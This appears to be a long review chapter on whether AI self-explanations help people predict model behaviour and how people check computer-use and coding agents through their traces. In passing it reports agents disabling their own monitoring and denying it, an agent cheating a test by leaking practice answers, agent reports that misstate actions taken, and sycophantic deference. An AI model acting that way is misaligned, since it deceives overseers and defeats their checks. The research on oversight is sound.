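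This change also affects how to interpret the main experiment, in which 208 people judged eight claims each. Because the researchers deliberately steered participants towards the AI, the results can't show how much attention people would pay to its explanations without that steering. Even so, participants reported using the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions and the explanation in 52 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim.

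People used the AI's prediction 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. These figures are not directly comparable with the results for the exam questions, which look much worse, because choosing to do more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong. The experiment also had no group without access to the evidence, so it is hard to say how much the documents helped.

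Explanations reduced checking. People opened all the documents 83 per cent of the time without an explanation, and 55 to 57 per cent of the time with one. The reduced checking did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the evidence and some participants compared them with it. One wrote that reading the explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Skipping the evidence could do more harm if the documents were longer or the explanations quoted selectively.

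People who thought aloud also wanted to know who had written the evidence. The researchers withheld the sources' names so that participants' opinions of them would not affect the results, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. In the main experiment, some participants tried to guess a source's quality from its style or its use of statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified a source.

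## Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Readers who misjudge how a model reached one answer might still learn enough from its explanation to predict its next answer. Researchers test this by changing the question and asking a person or a second model how the first model will answer, a method called counterfactual simulatability. Results from 2026 are mixed. In a small study, explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Explanations helped language models predict another model's decisions about patients and employees, but did not help them predict its unusual mistakes in open-ended conversations.

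### How the test works

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure. A model *M* answers a question *x* with *y* = *M*(*x*) and gives an explanation *e*. Researchers change the question to *x′* and record the new answer, *M*(*x′*). A predictor *P*, which can be a person or another model, predicts that answer twice:

- without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*)
- with the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*)

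The difference in accuracy measures what the explanation adds. The first prediction is needed because many new answers are easy to guess, especially when the two questions are nearly the same.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 answers whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It says no, because Oscars and pins have different purposes, shapes and weights, and the game would probably damage the awards. A second question supposes that the Oscars have been modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the objection about shape and weight, which suggests that GPT-4 will now say yes, but the objections about purpose and damage remain, which suggests that it will say no again. To help a user predict the answer, the explanation would have to show which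 objection mattered most.

### Twenty-eight people predict GPT-4

Hong and Roth took 50 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each. Their 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. The students predicted what a "robot" (GPT-4) would answer, even if they thought it was wrong, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. They then did the same while able to see GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

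| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swapped a key word for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
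| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| **All** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose by two percentage points (about 15 more correct predictions out of 700), which could easily be due to chance or to a second look at the same question. The figures for people are too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations consistently improved accuracy for people as well as for models. They are much better evidence that explanations can make people overconfident.

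The participants' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. The explanations were most useful when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. One participant read that a national programme gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the new question was almost the same as the old one, people had usually already predicted the same answer. When the new question changed a condition, the explanation often didn't mention that condition. One person, predicting whether GPT-4 would say a dealer could buy a Boeing 737, noted that the explanation included the phrase "if all conditions align" and that the conditions had now changed.

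Explanations could also mislead. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail was unrelated to the model's next answer.

These notes are weaker evidence of how people think than they may appear, because participants may have been following the instructions rather than describing their own reasoning. The instructions encouraged them to quote the explanation and gave sample answers that did so. For the first round, the instructions also suggested that similar questions should get similar answers.

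Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, and these seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and about 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. In one typical comparison, the explanation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 48 to 81 per cent. The model made a prediction in 91 per cent of cases with the explanation, up from 57 per cent without it, but its predictions were right only slightly more often, 88 per cent of the time compared with 84. If it had been forced to guess, it would have got some of the skipped cases right without the explanation, so the gain would have been smaller.

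### The evidence for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a much larger test, in which five models predicted the answers of 18 models. Four of the five were also among the 18. Most of the questions came from real datasets. A model might read a short description of a patient and say whether the patient has heart disease, or read about an employee and say whether they will soon leave the company. For the changed questions, the researchers looked in the same dataset for another patient or employee who differed in at most two respects, instead of inventing one. This avoided impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

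A predictor that is already right 90 per cent of the time can improve by only 10 points, so the paper divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. The normalised gain, or the share of errors that explanations removed, is 0.0955 ÷ 0.275, about 35 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that explanations lowered accuracy. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11 to 37 per cent. By the same formula, the people who predicted GPT-4 gained about 5 per cent, though on different questions.

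The averages combine very different results across topics. The normalised gain was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma 3 models had negative scores. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed that explanation would have predicted the same choice when the researchers swapped the men and women, but the model chose to swerve.

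In roughly 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, but that may overstate the problem, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

To test whether any sensible explanation would work equally well, the paper also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The replacements worked slightly worse, with a normalised gain of 28 to 33 per cent, averaged over each family of models, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for a model's own explanations. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 points.

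In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's focused on salary, rank, age and education. The new question described someone with more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when they were given its own explanation, but not when they were given Claude's.

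*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent, but explanations from another model gave about nine-tenths of the gain, even though that model was explaining its own decision and knew nothing about the model being predicted. Nisbett and Bellows's observers could likewise guess most of what the participants reported. The outside models also had an unusually hard task, and one that had studied hundreds of the predicted model's decisions might have explained them better than the predicted model did.

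### Explanations of unusual behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that is harder to explain. An AI agent read models' responses to a large collection of mostly real user messages, picked out surprising ones and edited the messages to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in one of 30. The error apparently came from the original names, which imply a range that the code does not produce.

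The researchers turned such experiments into true-or-false claims, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Predictors judged each claim after reading the conversation, with or without the model's answer when asked why it had behaved that way. The researchers tried five predictors, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, on two models' explanations. Without special training, neither model's explanations improved the predictions.

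Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. One of them describes that activity in words, but its descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

### Why the two results differ

Both papers tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 29 per cent on the dataset questions and gave no benefit on the unusual behaviour. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning text before answering only in the first study, but that can't be the main reason for the difference, since the Gemma 3 models there wrote none and still did well.

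The strength of the predictors does not explain it either, because Karvonen and colleagues found no gain even for their weakest predictors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points and stronger ones about 5, so one might expect very little gain for a predictor as strong as Opus 4.8.

The difference in inputs is a more likely reason. A description of an employee lists about a dozen facts, and the next employee differs in one or two of them. An explanation that includes length of service, for example, therefore has a good chance of covering the fact that changes. A long conversation contains far more details that could matter, including the names of parameters, and an explanation may leave out the one that the researchers edit. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the difference in tasks may be responsible.

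Their predictors also had more information to begin with, so an explanation had less to add. They saw the model's whole response, which often included some reasoning, whereas predictors in the other study saw only a short answer.

The choice of cases probably matters too. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was surprising, and for their false claims they used causes that the investigating agent had thought plausible enough to test. A model that explains itself by naming a plausible cause will often be wrong about such cases, but it will do much better on ordinary decisions, where the plausible cause is usually the real one.

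*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) provides some support for this. Hase and Potts kept only follow-up questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor could not succeed by giving its own answer. On two sets of questions, about logic and justice, reading the model's reasoning text then improved the predictor's accuracy by only 1.5 points. A direct test would apply the same selection to the patients and employees to measure how much of the 11 to 37 per cent remains.

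### Training models to explain themselves better

If researchers can score an explanation by how well it supports prediction, they can also train a model to raise that score. An explanation can score well even if it reveals bad behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. The rule is poor, but an auditor who knows it can predict when the model will refuse.

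Hase and Potts trained models with planted cues, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model used the first model's reasoning to predict what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to describe the cue's influence, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten version.

This worked well for cues. On logic problems, the second model detected 87 per cent of influenced answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still deferred to the user but disclosed this in its reasoning, writing that most people would disapprove but that "I will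 adjust my response to align with your perspective".

The benefit was much narrower than this example suggests. On follow-up questions without cues, accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on one kind of question did not help with the other. Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

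Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their experiments in two ways. In the first, a model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. This improved its predictions on new conversations and on planted cues it had never trained on, bringing them close to those of Opus 4.8 in most tests. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. Together with the small advantage in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, this suggests that an outsider with enough examples can learn most of what a model can report about itself.

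In the second, the model learned to write full explanations, including the experiments that would support them. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had done better with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to specific, confident statements that were often wrong. When the planted cue was a user's opinion, the trained Qwen3-8B's explanations named it as the cause in 84 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer and 82 per cent of those where it had not. Before training, both figures were about 1 per cent. The model had learned to give the kind of explanation researchers were looking for, whether or not it was true. The larger model did better, at 61 and 31 per cent.

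Training may also change the behaviour that a model is supposed to explain. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) therefore checks whether a trained model's explanations fit its original or new behaviour. It reports that they fit the new behaviour, even though the training answers stay the same.

### Why people may not gain what models gain

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models standing in for human readers, because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. *ConSim* (2025) acknowledges that they do not replace studies with people, but cites earlier work in which models and people tended to reach similar conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also uses a model this way, citing a positive correlation with people's evaluations of how useful explanations are. That correlation gives only limited support for the substitution, since people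 can find an explanation useful without making better predictions.

In Hong and Roth's study, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Models and people may also make different mistakes before they see an explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a new answer in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model gave the same one. Explanations reduced this to 12 to 20 per cent, so part of the measured gain comes from correcting this error. People who already assume that similar questions get similar answers would make fewer such errors to correct.

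*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that a model can also predict well while ignoring the explanation. People can do that too, but they also skim, get tired and lose track of long texts. Length may matter even for models, since the Qwen 3 models' reasoning text was about five times as long as the explanations they wrote for users and helped predictors less.

Training adds a further risk because it rewards explanations that help the predictor scoring them. Explanations that helped weak models and misled strong ones could help or mislead people. This matters less when the intended reader is another model, as when developers use one language model to monitor another's reasoning text. To learn whether the explanations help human supervisors, researchers would have to repeat the large experiments with people. The descriptions of patients and employees would be a good place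 to start, since they are short and explanations have helped model predictors most in those cases.

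## Checking a computer-use agent by its record of what it did

People miss many of the errors made by an agent that operates a computer, even though it leaves a record of its actions that they can compare with its account of the work. In principle, this record makes the agent easier to check than a language model that only answers questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record to make errors easier to find. People found errors faster with the new design but did not find more of them, and they felt more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

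### What the record contains

A computer-use agent is usually a language model connected to a web browser or a whole desktop. It receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking a button, receives a new screenshot, and continues until it treats the task as finished. The record it shows the user is its trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, studied an agent called Magentic-UI, whose trace has four main parts:

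- *Plan*: the steps the agent proposes before it starts.
- *Actions*: a line or more of text for each click, search or page visit.
- *Summaries*: a short account of each group of actions, and a final one with the answer.
- *Screenshots*: pictures of the browser taken at regular intervals and linked to the actions.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven such agents and listed similar elements, along with the agent's reasoning and current status.

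Some of these parts are better evidence than others. A screenshot shows what was on the screen, but a language model writes the plan and the summaries, which can be as unfaithful as any other explanation it writes. Most of a trace is also irrelevant to checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web-agent runs and judged that about three of the 12 steps in an average run were needed for this. The others were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation.

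### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first of the three Magentic-UI studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once and thought aloud as it worked. They could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
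| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one pizza failure, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

In most of the tuna failures, the agent did not scroll down to the website's appetiser section, although the heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

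These figures measure how well the person and the agent did together, not how many errors people noticed. Some participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The right answer could also depend on what the person wanted. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as using the average price or only weekend prices. If an agent picks one without saying so, its answer may be calculated correctly but not be what the person wanted.

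### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished, then judged whether its answer was right. They could always open the full trace.

- *Flowchart*: boxes for the main actions, joined in the order the agent took them.
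- *Citation*: a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- *Specification*: a checklist of what a correct answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum membership doesn't want to bring guests.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
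| Correct judgements when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. But each design had its own three tasks, only two of them with wrong answers, so the flowchart may have come last because the errors in its tasks were harder to spot. People also spent longest on the specification and went back to the original trace most often when using it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so some of its advantage may have come from the extra reading.

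Participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference, at 3.00, but the eight people who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first. Participants apparently valued the detail but disliked having to read it.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most prominent reason in their comments was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

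A reasonable plan is weak evidence because successful and failed runs usually have one. The sensible way to price the aquarium passes is to look up the prices, multiply and subtract, and an agent can plan to do this whether or not it later finds the youth price. How far any feature of a trace should change a person's mind depends on how much more common it is when the answer is right:

odds that the answer is right = odds beforehand × (share of right runs with the feature ÷ share of wrong runs with it)

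Suppose half of the agent's answers are right, and 95 per cent of right runs and 90 per cent of wrong ones have a reasonable plan. Seeing such a plan should then raise a person's confidence from 50 to only 51 per cent. If a screenshot of the actual youth price appears in 90 per cent of right runs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, seeing it should raise their confidence to 90 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

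An unreasonable process is much more informative than a reasonable one. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the task required checking whether a reviewer had a child, and the agent never did. A flowchart can reveal a missing step, but it doesn't show how well the agent carried out the steps it took.

Supporting evidence could be persuasive in the same way. Another participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The Frogger rationales and the one-sided arguments in the false-trust experiment had a similar appeal because they gave readers an explanation that would have fit a good decision.

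### Finding errors faster without finding more

The final study, with 12 new participants, tested a display that kept the full trace and added the checklist and assumptions. It linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it and a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had met it. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

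The researchers report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
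| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors in this sample. They wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, which accounts for the improvement.

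The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. With the new display this difference disappeared, so a supervisor who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would lose most of the benefit of rechecking.

These results are based on 11 missed errors with each display. The interval for the difference in confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for the difference in time includes zero. The researchers note that many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

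The green ticks are a likely cause of the misplaced confidence. The researchers made the checklist by hand from the agent's trace, and it didn't test the agent's claims, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick. One participant complained that "it just seems like it's 100% confident". Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

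### Reports that do not match the actions

Mistakes like the missing side order also appeared in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study in which eight people thought aloud while reviewing the work of three computer-use agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. The most frequent error was that an agent described one action but carried out another, although the researchers don't say how often this happened. In one case the activity list included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Agents can also give false reports about safeguards. ABC News reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

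Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers, usually finish with a written report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with logs of what the agents did in thousands of real sessions. The average report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. That is not a fault in itself, since a report that mentioned every file the agent opened would be useless as a summary.

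A more serious finding is that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the work had departed from it. The researchers reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of basic actions, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report appears, in order, in each of the others:

drift towards the plan = share of *R* found in *P* − share of *R* found in *L*

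Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads it, edits it twice and stops. If it then reports that it read, edited and tested, all of its report matches the plan but only two-thirds matches the log. The drift is the difference, one-third. Reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log, but the drift grew as the work diverged from the plan. The categories are too broad to show that any particular report was false.

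Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, using a language model to compare ambiguous ones with the log. They abandoned the count after checking 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had marked 66 claims as supported, but the human coder found no support for 37 of them. Using one language model to check another's reports may therefore be unreliable.

Programmers seem to know that they should not simply believe an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 67.0 per cent said they checked reasoning traces or logs, and 62.6 per cent said they had doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking. Their doubts do not prove that the claims were false, and they may check less than they say. Some 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of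 time, fatigue or too much information. Even so, 73.0 per cent believed that they fully understood how their agents behaved.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had a sensible rule of intervening to look more closely whenever an agent reported work without showing what it had changed.

An agent's statement that it has checked its own work is not much reassurance either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands. It reports that they tried to verify their finished work 99.5 per cent of the time, yet many wrong results survived. When a check exposed an error, the agents fixed it only about half the time. Since nearly every run includes a check, the presence of one can't help a reader tell good runs from bad ones.

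### Displays that make facts easier to find

Other experiments have had better results from redesigning the trace. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows an agent's reasoning, commands, files and use of time in separate views. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long runs, using the new interface for one run and a standard dashboard for the other. With the new interface, accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent (p = 0.031) and the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds (p = 0.023). People also reported less effort and frustration.

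Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the improvement came from how the new one arranged it. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed, because it depends partly on a single score of 50 per cent with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84 per cent.

HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues' system, picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Someone who asks for the cheapest flat in Detroit can immediately see whether the agent searched the right city, and correct the search on the page. In a test with 14 people, HANSEL significantly reduced time and effort on the tasks they completed correctly. That comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong, so it would miss errors caused by a misleading display.

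### Looking up a fact and noticing an error

The AgentGUI and Magentic-UI results are compatible if looking up facts and noticing errors are different skills, which they probably are. The AgentGUI quiz told participants what to look for and roughly where to find it, but someone checking an agent's work has to think of the question first. For example, a tidy calculation of aquarium prices does not prompt the reader to ask whether the family lives in Washington.

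The evidence may also be missing from the trace. A participant in the final Magentic-UI study pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Pages the agent never opened do not appear in its screenshots.

In one run from the AgentGUI study, an agent had to improve the instructions that another model followed when answering medical questions. It broke the rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into those instructions, which then scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on the real test. A participant could correctly identify which file the agent had saved without suspecting that it had cheated, so a person could have one of the two skills without the other. Because participants worked through a list of questions, the study could not show whether they would have noticed the cheating unprompted.

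People seem to find an agent's errors much more easily when they know there is one to find. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people screen recordings of three tasks that web agents had failed to complete. All six found problems, taking about 15 minutes in total, though they were often unsure of the cause. By contrast, in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) had 31 first-time users think aloud while working with two commercial agents. Many did not notice errors as they happened, and one said, "I didn't realize it was failing." One of the agents tended to freeze without an error message, and users complained that the logs buried important events in dense, uniform text.

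Those two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a warning. A better experiment would give everyone the same traces and tell only half the participants that something had gone wrong. It should also include plenty of successful runs, because people who expect an error may see errors that are not there.

If the difficulty is thinking of the right question, a display could supply it. A checklist can replace "Is anything wrong?" with a specific question such as "Did the agent find a youth price?", which a person can look up. After-Action Review for AI may have worked partly in this way, by making people say what the agent should have done. The checklist in the Magentic-UI study supplied the questions but also filled in the agent's answers. Leaving the boxes empty until the person has opened the screenshot might work better, though nobody has tested this.

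A display could also point out contradictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 per cent of failed runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A program that compared the log with the cart would have found two items instead of three, and could have shown the participant that discrepancy instead of another summary.

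### Checking before the end

People might also catch more errors if they checked shorter stretches of work, because mistakes accumulate over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get ten in a row right about 60 per cent of the time. But approving every step could be as much work for a person as doing the task alone.

Zhou and colleagues calculate when to ask a person for a check by comparing the time the check takes with the expected time needed to find a mistake later and redo the work that followed it. In one example, the steps of a five-step task have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent, and every check, diagnosis and repeated step takes equally long. After checking step 1, the person should check steps 2 and 3 separately, then let the agent run to the end.

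In a simulation with planted errors, 48 people tried both this schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the time to finish a task by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it.

But the calculation assumes that people always judge correctly whether the work so far is right. In the model, once they approve a step, everything before it counts as correct and they never recheck it. A person who believed the log about the three items would approve the cart, and would then search for the mistake only in steps after it happened.
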